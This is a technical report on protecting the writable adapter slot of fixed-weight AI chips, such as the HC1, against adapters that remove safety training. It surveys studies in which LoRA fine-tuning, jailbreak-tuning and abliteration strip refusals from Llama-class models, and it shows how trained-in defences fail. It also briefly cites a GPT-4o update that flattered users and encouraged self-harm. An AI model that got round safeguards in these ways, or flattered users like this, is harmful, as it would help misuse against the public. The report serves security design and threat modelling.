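# Securing the writable adapter slot on a fixed-weight AI chip against safety removal

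## The fixed weights and the writable adapter slot

A fixed-weight chip runs one particular AI model, because the factory builds that model's weights into the silicon and nobody can rewrite them afterwards. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training tunes, and inference means using them to produce text. Graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for inference, hold the weights in rewritable memory, so an operator can swap models in minutes. Fixing the weights removes that flexibility but makes the chip faster and reduces its power consumption.

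Building a model's weights into a chip's wiring also appears to protect against tampering. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain harmful requests, and anyone who holds a model's weights on ordinary hardware can train those refusals away. Nobody can retrain weights that are part of the wiring. But a chip that nobody could adjust would be of limited use to customers, so designers put a small writable memory, called the adapter slot, beside the fixed weights. The slot holds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the chip adds to the fixed ones to change how the model behaves. A company might use one to teach the model legal vocabulary or a house style. An adapter can also be used for safety removal, which means making the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The protection that fixed weights seem to give therefore depends on who controls what goes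 into the slot.

### The HC1

The best-documented chip of this kind is the HC1, which the Toronto startup Taalas announced in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. On its *Products* page, Taalas calls the HC1 a "technology demonstrator" and says it is made on a 6-nanometre process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with 53 billion transistors on a die of 815 square millimetres. The die is close to the largest a chip factory can print in one exposure.

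The die holds two kinds of memory, which Paresh Kharya, who runs products at Taalas, described in an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. The model's weights are in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes through the pattern of the chip's metal layers. The other kind is SRAM, a fast memory that the chip can rewrite at any time. It holds the adapters and the attention cache (intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip would otherwise have to recompute for each new word). Kharya did not explain how the chip divides the SRAM between the two. The company is keeping most of the architecture secret, but its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told the same interviewer that a single transistor both stores four bits and performs the multiplication that goes with them.

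Putting a new model on the chip requires new silicon but not a whole new design. Taalas changes two metal layers out of more than a hundred, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), and Taalas quotes about two months from receiving a model to having working cards. Although that is quick for a chip, it is very slow for a security fix. If someone finds a fault in the base model after the cards have shipped, the owner can replace the cards or try to correct the fault through the writable memory. The slot can therefore be used to repair the model as well as to damage it, which is one reason a vendor might not want to seal it.

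The reason to accept all this is speed. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 reaches 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user in Taalas's own test. A journalist who tried the public demo got almost 16,000, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so Taalas's figure looks about right. The same article gives roughly 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200 GPU on this model and 1,936 for Cerebras, the fastest of the specialised competitors it lists. One HC1 card draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten of them draws 2,500.

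The design sacrifices precision as well as flexibility. Model weights usually have 16 bits each, but the HC1 uses a custom 3-bit format for some and 6 bits for others. Bajic concedes that this loses some quality compared with the same model on a GPU. Test results for the ordinary 16-bit Llama, including safety tests, are therefore only approximate evidence about the version on the chip, and finding out how that version responds to harmful requests requires testing the HC1 itself.

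Taalas planned a second-generation chip, the HC2, that would use standard 4-bit floating-point weights and hold about 20 billion of them, compared with 8 billion on the HC1. In February the company expected to put a frontier-class model on the HC2 and deploy it in the winter. A model that large would need many chips. The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 35 cards. An adapter for such a model would presumably be spread over many chips too, leaving dozens of slots to secure instead of one.

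AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD announced the deal's completion on 17 November, at a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on conditions. As of 20 November, LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) still could not say how AMD planned to fit the technology into its product range. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* considers possibilities ranging from AMD keeping the engineers and scrapping the chips to a hybrid in which reprogrammable logic computes the corrections for a fine-tuned model. The HC1's own slot may therefore never ship in volume, but the combination it demonstrates, a fixed model plus a writable correction, will probably outlast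 the chip.

### What an adapter adds

The HC1 supports adapters of the commonest kind, LoRA, which stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large weight matrices. Take one such matrix, $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would change all $mn$ of its entries. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The adapted matrix is

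$$W' = W + BA$$

The number $r$ is the rank, and people typically choose a small value such as 8 or 16. The adapter needs only $r(m+n)$ numbers for this matrix.

On a GPU the operator can work out $W'$ once and store it in place of $W$. A chip with $W$ in ROM has no such option, so it has to apply the correction while it runs. For an input $x$,

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The fixed part of the chip supplies the first term, the second comes from the numbers in the writable memory, and the chip adds them. Taalas has not published its circuit, but any fixed-weight chip that supports LoRA has to do something equivalent. Up to rounding, the result is the same as rewriting $W$. The model's behaviour therefore depends on $W'$, even though a vendor can truthfully say that the weights in $W$ are physically unchangeable.

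The product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, so the adapter can shift the matrix's output in at most $r$ independent directions, whereas full retraining could shift it in thousands. Experiments are needed to determine whether an adapter within this limit can remove the model's refusals.

The arithmetic does settle how big an adapter is. A common choice is to adapt two matrices in each layer of the model, the query and value projections, which belong to the attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones). Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token internally as a list of 4,096 numbers. Its query projection is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Its value projection is smaller, with 1,024 rows, because the model shares values between groups of attention heads. At rank 16:

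| Part of the model | Shape of $W$ | Weights in $W$ | Adapter parameters, $16(m+n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Value projection | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Both, in one layer | | 20,971,520 | 212,992 |
| Both, in all 32 layers | | 671,088,640 | 6,815,744 |

The whole adapter has about 6.8 million parameters, or 0.085% of the model's eight billion. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about 14 megabytes. A larger adapter, with the same rank but covering all seven large matrices in each layer, has about 42 million parameters and takes up 84 megabytes, still only about 0.5% of the model.

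Taalas's launch post and product page don't give the size of the HC1's SRAM or the largest adapter rank the chip accepts, but the 14-megabyte rank-16 adapter can be roughly compared with the attention cache. For each token of text, Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 numbers per layer, or 65,536 in all, which take up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits. The adapter therefore needs as much room as the cache for 104 tokens, a short paragraph. Taalas measured the chip's speed with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The cache for that would take around 260 megabytes at 16 bits, or 65 megabytes if the chip stores it at 4 bits. The adapter is small compared with what the SRAM already has to hold, so it would be unwise to rely on lack of space to keep a harmful adapter out.

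Academic chip designers have arrived at much the same pairing of ROM and adapters as Taalas. ROMA, a design for running language models on personal devices, stores a compressed base model in ROM and keeps the LoRA weights and attention cache in SRAM, which is very nearly how Kharya describes the HC1. It is sized for a Llama model with three billion weights at 4 bits or eight billion at 2 bits. BitROM and TOM go further and restrict every fixed weight to −1, 0 or 1. BitROM fits two such weights into a single transistor, holds part of the attention cache in a denser kind of on-chip memory, and includes LoRA adapters so that a device can take on new tasks. TOM turns the fixed weights into logic gates, so that a weight of zero takes up no area, and spreads its SRAM adapters across the die, next to the ROM banks they correct.

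ROMA and TOM both build on QLoRA, a method that compresses the base model heavily and trains the adapter at higher precision, usually 16 bits in software. This suits a fixed-weight chip because the base is so large that every bit saved per weight matters, while the adapter is small enough to store at higher precision and can recover some of the accuracy lost to compression. For security, this means that the adapter, which is loaded last, holds the most precise and most easily changed weights on the chip. In a layout like TOM's, the adapter slot is physically many small memories rather than a single socket.

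### Who can write to the slot

Little public information is available about the adapter slot. Bajic's launch post mentions adapters only in half a sentence, which states that the HC1 supports fine-tuning through LoRA. Kharya told The Next Platform that the company supports "adapters and customizations". Neither source specifies who may load an adapter, whether the chip verifies what it receives, or whether anyone can find out afterwards which adapter is in use. The product page and AMD's announcement of the purchase don't mention adapters.

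Taalas has also filed a patent application titled "Computing architecture with model core and fine-tuning portion", which the US patent office published in July 2025 as number 20250238726. The application appears in Trea's *Lejla Bajic*, a listing named after Taalas's co-founder and chief operating officer. Its title describes the division between fixed weights and a writable adapter, but the title alone doesn't establish whether the application covers access control. Anyone assessing a Taalas-derived product should start by reading the application's full text.

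A second patent application concerns writable memory on the same chip as a processor. Prosecution Insights' *Integrated Random Access Memory Using Inverter Loops* reproduces a US examiner's January 2026 response to it, which rejected many of the claims because earlier patents described the same thing. As the examiner quotes them, the claims cover a circuit that writes a value to a memory cell when it receives that cell's address, and another that reads it back. They include no step that checks who sent the value. This is weak evidence about the HC1. The document doesn't connect the memory to that chip, and engineers normally put access control outside the memory cell, so a patent on the cell would have little reason to cover it.

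Outsiders have no public basis for assuming that the HC1 has a check. It may still have one, because startups often leave security details out of launch material, and a customer under a confidentiality agreement may know more. A buyer who needs the slot to be secure should treat the check as absent until AMD documents it.

How much the gap matters depends on who runs the hardware. Taalas launched the HC1 as a chatbot and an online inference service, so its first users only sent text to the company's machines. Taalas's servers decide which adapter loads in that case, and a check inside the chip would mainly guard against the company's staff and intruders. A customer who buys the card, however, plugs it into an ordinary server over PCI Express, the standard connection for graphics cards. The host computer normally supplies whatever goes into such a card's memory, so if the chip checks nothing,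 whoever administers the server chooses the adapter. AMD mostly sells hardware for other people to run, so its plan to build Taalas technology into complete systems suggests that customers will run the hardware themselves.

The adapter slot may not be the only writable part that matters. According to XPU.pub, the ROM in a Taalas design can hold indices into a lookup table, or codebook, instead of the weights themselves. In the site's example, each weight is an 8-bit index into a table of 256 16-bit values. The indices are permanent, but the chip loads the table into writable memory at start-up or while running, which the site says lets one chip run later fine-tuned versions of its model. This table occupies 512 bytes, and changing one entry alters every weight that points to it. The site also describes layer maps, which are settings that determine how the chip connects its blocks of logic.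 The chip loads these at start-up or later too.

XPU.pub gives no source for these details, and Bajic's post mentions only two adjustable features, LoRA adapters and the length of text the model can handle, so it is uncertain whether the HC1 works this way. If it does, locking only the adapter memory would leave other ways to change the model, and a vendor's claim about the slot would also need to cover codebooks and layer maps. A useful question for any vendor is which writable values on the chip can affect the model's output, and what checks each of them.

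### The security vocabulary

The answers will come in the terms of hardware security, and a few of those need defining first.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct two files that have the same hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same 14-megabyte adapter by comparing 32-byte hashes.

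A signature identifies who approved a file, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash using a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The person or body whose signature a chip accepts is its signing authority. In a load check, the chip verifies an adapter's signature before using the adapter. A valid signature is evidence only of approval, so an adapter that strips out refusals passes the check if the signing authority signed it.

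An attacker could defeat the check by replacing the component that performs it, so that component must be checked too. This chain of checks ends at the root of trust, the part of a device that all its other security checks depend on and that nothing else checks. In most chips, it includes the boot ROM, which holds the unchangeable first code the chip runs, and a public key or its hash that the manufacturer has stored permanently. The mask ROM that holds the HC1's model weights keeps them from changing but does not verify anything. A chip can have gigabytes of mask ROM and no root of trust, so evidence that the model is in ROM does not show that the chip has secure boot.

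A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor mode that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and its other software. Cloud companies offer TEEs to customers who do not want to rely on the company's good behaviour. Running the software that loads adapters into the slot inside a TEE could prevent the server's administrator from interfering with it.

Attestation is a signed report from a device stating what it has loaded. A chip with attestation could report the hash of the adapter in its slot, and a regulator or customer elsewhere could compare that hash with a list of approved ones. Unlike a load check, which works without anyone monitoring the chip, attestation does not stop an adapter from loading. It protects only if someone reads the report and can respond to an unapproved hash, for example by refusing to send the machine any work.

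## How much safety an adapter can remove

Load checks, TEEs and attestation cost money and make a chip more awkward to use, so they are worth having only if a hostile adapter can do real damage and the fixed model can't resist it unaided. Both seem to be true. In published experiments on models about the size of the HC1's, adapters removed most of the refusals and left the models nearly as capable as before, and no defence trained into a model reliably stopped this. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better, but it protects against a narrower set of harms.

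These experiments all ran on ordinary hardware, but they are relevant to a fixed-weight chip because LoRA leaves the base weights alone there too.

### Early results

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to train adapters for the Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had put a great deal of safety work into. On their own test of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-weight model refused 744, or 95%. With the adapter, it refused five, or 0.6%. They then added 103 requests about copyright, a subject the adapter's training had not covered, and the adapted model refused 1.9% of the whole set. It scored about one percentage point higher than the original on each of two tests of general ability.

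The set-up was about as close to a fixed-weight chip as a GPU experiment gets. Lermen and colleagues froze the base weights and compressed them to 8 bits each, so only the adapter changed the model's behaviour. They also suggested that future defences pursue the modest goal of guaranteeing that a model can withstand hostile LoRA training up to a certain rank. That guarantee would suit a fixed-weight chip well, because the designer sets the largest rank the slot accepts. None of the defences described below provides it.

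Removing refusals soon became cheaper. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), standard methods stripped the safety training from Llama 3 8B, the immediate predecessor of the model on the HC1, in five minutes on one GPU for under 50 cents. Newer methods took one minute. The result can be an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. One person can make the file and everyone else can download it, so whoever writes to the slot doesn't need to know how to train a model.

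Removing safety training also takes very little data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured the share of 330 forbidden requests that drew an answer GPT-4 gave the worst possible rating. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the figure was 0.3% before tampering, 50% after training on ten harmful examples and 80% after training on a hundred. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 1.8% to 88.8% after ten examples, which they submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. They concluded that safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model. However, their main Llama experiments retrained all the weights, so the figures don't establish that an adapter can remove safety training with so few examples.

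### TamperBench

These studies used different tests and methods of attack, so their numbers are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

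Six of the nine kinds of attack train the model on harmful material. Two train it on harmless text, to imitate a customer with no bad intentions. The last disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt while it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and training method, the researchers tried 40 versions of the attack and reported the most damaging. This is a sensible way to test a security claim, since a real attacker can also make repeated attempts.

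The researchers scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they are. They discarded any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, by more than 10% of its original value. They set this limit because an attack can easily make a model compliant but much less capable. When they selected attacks for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut one Qwen model's exam score from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little help to a criminal.

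Even with this limit, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The average scores for the six harmful kinds of training were:

| Harmful training | Run as a LoRA adapter? | Average score, 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, "competing objectives" | Yes | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | No | 0.82 |
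| LoRA fine-tuning | Yes | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, "backdoor" | Yes | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning in another language | No | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, "style modulation" | Yes | 0.76 |

An adapter's low rank barely protects the model against safety removal. Plain LoRA scored within 0.01 of retraining every weight, and the most damaging method, jailbreak-tuning, also used an adapter. It trains a model to comply when a request includes a jailbreak, a phrasing designed to get around refusals. The "competing objectives" version produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Making the base weights unchangeable therefore does little to limit an attacker who controls the slot.

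The exact scores depend on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues graded the same attacks with a second automatic judge, the average across harmful attacks on the undefended Llama 3 8B chat model fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Most comparisons between models came out the same way with both judges. The 0.74 figure is therefore not a precise floor, but the finding that all of the models are easy to tamper with doesn't depend on the exact scores.

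One of the side experiments used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it the closest published test to the HC1. The best LoRA attacks scored around 0.63, or around 0.7 with a larger set of harmful examples. These figures are lower than the averages in the table. A refusal scores 0 and no answer can score more than 1, so an average of 0.63 means the model complied with at least 63% of the requests.

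Larger models were no better at resisting safety removal. In a smaller set of trials, a harmful LoRA adapter brought a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to a score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. Part of the increase may reflect better writing, because the grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which larger models produce more often. Either way, a vendor that moves from an 8-billion-weight chip to a much larger model shouldn't expect the added size to protect the model.

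### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

Some adapters weaken refusals even though nobody intended them to. Qi and colleagues also trained their two models on popular collections of ordinary, useful examples. Afterwards, the Llama model gave the worst-rated answers to between 12% and 19% of forbidden requests, depending on the collection, up from 0.6% or less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% on another. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data brought the 31.8% down to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

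TamperBench found the same effect. After training on harmless text, the Llama 3 8B chat model averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.85 after hostile training. The 0.35 probably overstates the harm that usually results when an ordinary company trains an adapter once with sensible choices, since the researchers again picked the most damaging of 40 versions.

So a signing authority can't rely on its customers' honesty. A law firm could, in good faith, submit an adapter for contract language that also makes the model more willing to help with fraud. Someone has to test the adapter itself before signing it.

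Fixed weights do make safety removal easier to reverse. A company that has retrained all of a model's weights needs a copy of the originals to restore the old behaviour. The owner of a fixed-weight chip only has to remove the adapter, because the original model is still in the ROM, with whatever refusals it had when the chip left the factory.

### Defences trained into the model

If a model could be trained so that its refusals survived later tampering, the slot would need much less protection. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. One of the best known, TAR (tampering attack resistance), simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. Another, SEAM, tries to make hostile fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability.

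The five hardened models in TamperBench did little better than the ordinary one. One used CRL, a method that changes how the model represents harmful requests internally. CRL reduced accidental damage, lowering the score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but the worst-case score after hostile training was 0.87, compared with 0.88 without a defence.

TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, and after hostile training the model still refused 38% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The second grader rated TAR more favorably still, giving it an average score of 0.41 against 0.76 for the undefended model. But TAR also made the model much less capable. Even before tampering, it got about 18% on MMLU-Pro, where the ordinary version got about 45% and guessing would get around 10%. Some of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format,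 but the score rose to only 24% when Hossain and colleagues used a grader that overlooked format. Customers are unlikely to want a chip with that model on it.

They also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score after hostile training within 0.04 of the undefended figure on the two chat models. CTRL and T-Vaccine pushed the Llama models' exam scores below chance, and hostile training still raised harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

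The defences worked better against a weakened attack, in which the training was short and only a small share of its data was harmful. After the researchers tuned the defences for this attack, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. A version of TAR cut the Llama chat model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. These tuned defences all still ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength LoRA attack.

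Whether the weakened attack is realistic depends on who runs the training. A company that offers a fine-tuning service can limit how long a customer trains and inspect the data, so a defence that holds up against short, mostly harmless training could be useful to it. The adapter slot receives a finished adapter, so the chip can't control how long someone trained it or on what data. A vendor who cites one of these defences should be able to say how strong an attack it was tested against and who ran the test.

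Defences tend to perform worse in independent tests than in the papers that propose them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this field and found that these papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other teams attack the same defences, the best last for only several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues expect that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them burdensome.

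*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) suggests why these defences fail. The researchers tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with and without TAR and SEAM. Their main attack was abliteration, a well-known method that suppresses refusals by editing a model's weights directly, without training. SEAM had cut harmful answers to 2% or less on three sets of harmful requests, but abliteration raised them to between 73% and 96%. These rates count an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variants worked on a request, which favours the attacker, but ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the success rate of the full set on average.

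TAR held up better in that experiment, though not consistently. On the three sets, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5% to 26%, from 4% to 62%, and from an already high 29% to 33%. In a separate experiment in the same paper, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time on the first set, compared with the 26% above. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, from 68% to 47.4%, so its damage to general ability also appeared outside TamperBench.

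Kuo and colleagues ran abliteration on ordinary rewritable weights and did not test a model with a fixed base, so those percentages don't carry over directly to a chip. Their fine-tuning results are more relevant. After hostile fine-tuning, the unprotected model gave harmful answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. The best combination, TAR plus a new defence of their own, lowered the rate to 43%. No defence brought the rate back to its level before the attack.

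Their explanation is that a model learns a lot of harmful knowledge in its original training, and that safety training hides this knowledge without removing it. A defence against one way of uncovering it leaves the other ways open. If this is right, better refusal training is unlikely to make the slot safe.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and removed documents on the subject from the training text of some of them. The filter flagged documents containing suspicious keywords, and in one version a small classifier then rechecked some of those documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version discarded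 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless, yet the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with conventional defences. Harmless training didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the leading conventional defences. The paper pools the full fine-tuning and LoRA runs, so it gives no separate result for adapters.

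Ten thousand training steps is not a lot in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training data. Their harmless stand-in for dangerous biology is part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous equivalent might be harder to assemble. They say nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is.

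Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding a conventional defence helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The tests were multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge, so they didn't measure whether anyone could do something dangerous with the answers. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and warn that it will be hard to apply where harmful and useful knowledge are closely entangled, as with attacking and defending computer systems.

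Filtering also does little about a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on particular scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, and a model that has never seen those facts can't easily reconstruct them. Writing abuse or agreeing to a bad request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost anything.

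The two approaches therefore protect against different things, and the choice between them matters more on a fixed-weight chip. A company that serves a model from its own computers can patch or withdraw it, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, but a GPU owner can choose to install a safer version. The owner of a fixed-weight chip would have to buy a new chip to do the same.

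A corrective adapter could strengthen weak refusals, but it would sit in the same slot that a hostile adapter would use, so it would work only until somebody replaced it. Any dangerous knowledge in the ROM stays there for the life of the card. If the ROM never contained that knowledge, a hostile adapter has to supply it as well as remove the refusals, and the adapter is a tiny fraction of the model's size. This should make the attack harder on a chip than on a GPU, where the attacker can retrain all the weights, although no experiment has compared the two.

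A mistake in the filter is equally permanent. If it misses a topic, that knowledge stays in the chip's weights, and if it removes too much, legitimate users have to get the missing knowledge through an adapter or the prompt. The developer also has to decide what to filter before the model's main training begins. Taalas put Meta's finished model on the HC1, and a vendor in that position can only choose among models that other companies have already trained. A buyer worried about biological or chemical weapons could reasonably ask what the developer left out of the training data, and whether anyone has tried to train it back in.

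Neither approach keeps an adapter from making the model more likely to help, so the hardware would have to prevent that. Casper and colleagues briefly consider hardware locking, in which a model runs only on secure hardware that has certified it. They say it would be useful in niche applications at best, partly because it needs highly specialised equipment. That objection is weaker for a fixed-weight chip, because its buyers have already chosen specialised equipment. The chip would still need secure hardware, and Taalas has not documented any for the HC1.

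### What nobody has tested

No one has published a test of safety removal on an HC1, so the evidence above comes from similar models on different hardware. The most important difference is precision. The HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights are coarser than the 8-bit weights in the experiment by Lermen and colleagues. *Badllama 3* included QLoRA among its methods, but QLoRA doesn't use the HC1's custom format.

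Coarse weights may have changed how often the model refuses even before an adapter is loaded, since Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken safety. They might also make adapters less effective, particularly those trained on the ordinary version of Llama. It would be unwise to count on this, because weights too coarse for a harmful adapter to work would probably stop the useful ones from working too. Anyone with a card could test the effect on adapters fairly easily, and a vendor who wants to claim that its chip resists safety removal should publish the result.

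The other uncertainty is how much harm would follow. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a convincing answer can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that small ones give less detailed help after tampering because they know less. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues judged the danger from misuse of existing models to be limited, and they were working with a model almost nine times the size of the HC1's. An 8-billion-weight model from 2024 is unlikely to give a competent criminal much technical help that a search engine wouldn't.

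It could still produce abuse, scams and persuasive falsehoods, which need little expertise, and the HC1 would produce them very quickly. For more serious harms, the slot on this chip probably matters less than the slots on its successors. The experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion weights give no reason to expect that refusals would be harder to remove from the larger model planned for the HC2.

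## Deciding what the lock must prevent, and for whom

A buyer can't test a vendor's claim that "the adapter slot is secure" if it doesn't specify what the chip should reject, who might attack it, and what resources that attacker has. A testable version might read: "A customer who rents this chip over the internet, with $10,000 and several weeks to spend, cannot make it run an adapter that our signing authority has not approved." A tester could check this by renting the chip and trying to run an unapproved adapter within that budget and time.

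Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers who evaluate the safety of AI models routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, or state them inconsistently. Zhang wants them to write these assumptions down before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. For a chip, this would also stop a vendor from waiting to see which attackers failed before deciding which ones the lock was meant to stop.

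### Five properties of an adapter

A claim about the slot has to state which property of the adapter the chip guarantees. Five properties are worth separating, because a chip can guarantee some without the others.

| Property | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Approved source | The chip runs an adapter that the signing authority never approved |
| Unaltered | Somebody changes an approved adapter before it reaches the chip |
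| Current | The chip runs an adapter that the signing authority has since withdrawn |
| Permitted on this chip | The chip runs an adapter approved for another customer, product or base model |
| Safe in behaviour | The chip runs an adapter that weakens the model's refusals |

Engineers who send updates to small connected devices have dealt with most of this for years. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran, 2022) lists the information that should accompany an update to a device's built-in software and the threats that make this information necessary, including unapproved, replaced, outdated and mismatched files.

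A valid signature shows who signed the adapter and that it hasn't been altered since, but not that it is current, because old signatures stay valid. An early draft by Moran describes the resulting attack, called rollback, in which someone sends a device an old but properly signed file and then exploits a known flaw in it. The signing authority can guard against rollback by including a version number in the signed data, provided the chip stores the lowest version it should still accept.

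Permission works in much the same way. The signed data can name the chips, customers and base model that the adapter is for, and the chip can compare those with its own identity. For example, testers might approve an adapter that lets a hospital pharmacy's model discuss lethal drug doses but strongly object to the same adapter in a toy, even though it would be unaltered and its signature would be genuine.

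The signed data cannot establish that an adapter behaves safely. The signing authority could add a field reading "safe", but the signature would show only that the authority had written it. The research organisation RAND is less precise in a table of security controls for AI developers, which says that hashes, checksums and signatures help maintain a model's intended behaviour. That is fair when a developer checks its own finished model, because unchanged weights behave as they did when the developer tested them, but an adapter from an outside supplier may never have been tested in this way.

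Testing the adapter provides only limited evidence. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. When describing the adapter's behaviour, a vendor can honestly claim only that particular testers looked for particular harms and didn't find them.

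A claim should also cover the adapter's whole route to the chip. The chip designer Arm did this for its firmware update interface. Its *Security Risk Assessment* covers threats to the entire update process as well as to the interface itself.

### Four attackers

A remote intruder breaks into the server that feeds the chip and never touches the hardware. The intruder would usually aim to change a service that other people rely on. A load check inside the chip is well suited to stopping this, because taking over the server doesn't give the intruder the signing key unless the key is stored there.

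A dishonest adapter supplier does not need to break in and can instead submit a hostile adapter for signing, hoping that the reviewers miss the problem. If they do, the adapter arrives from an approved source, unaltered, current and permitted, so a correctly working chip will load it.

A customer who rents a hosted chip has a legitimate account but doesn't control the machine. If the service accepts only text, the customer has no ordinary route to the slot. If it accepts uploaded adapters, any customer could be a dishonest supplier.

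An owner who holds the chip controls the server it plugs into and can take as long as they like to attack it. They can also try fault injection, which means physically disturbing the chip, for example through its power supply, to cause an error. Moran's early draft puts physical access out of scope, so a vendor could follow its guidance carefully and still have no defense against such an owner.

### Grading the attackers

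These descriptions cover what access each attacker has, but not how much skill, time and money. RAND has a scale for that, which it calls operational capacity (OC). RAND (2024) introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting models from theft, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical examples |
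|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
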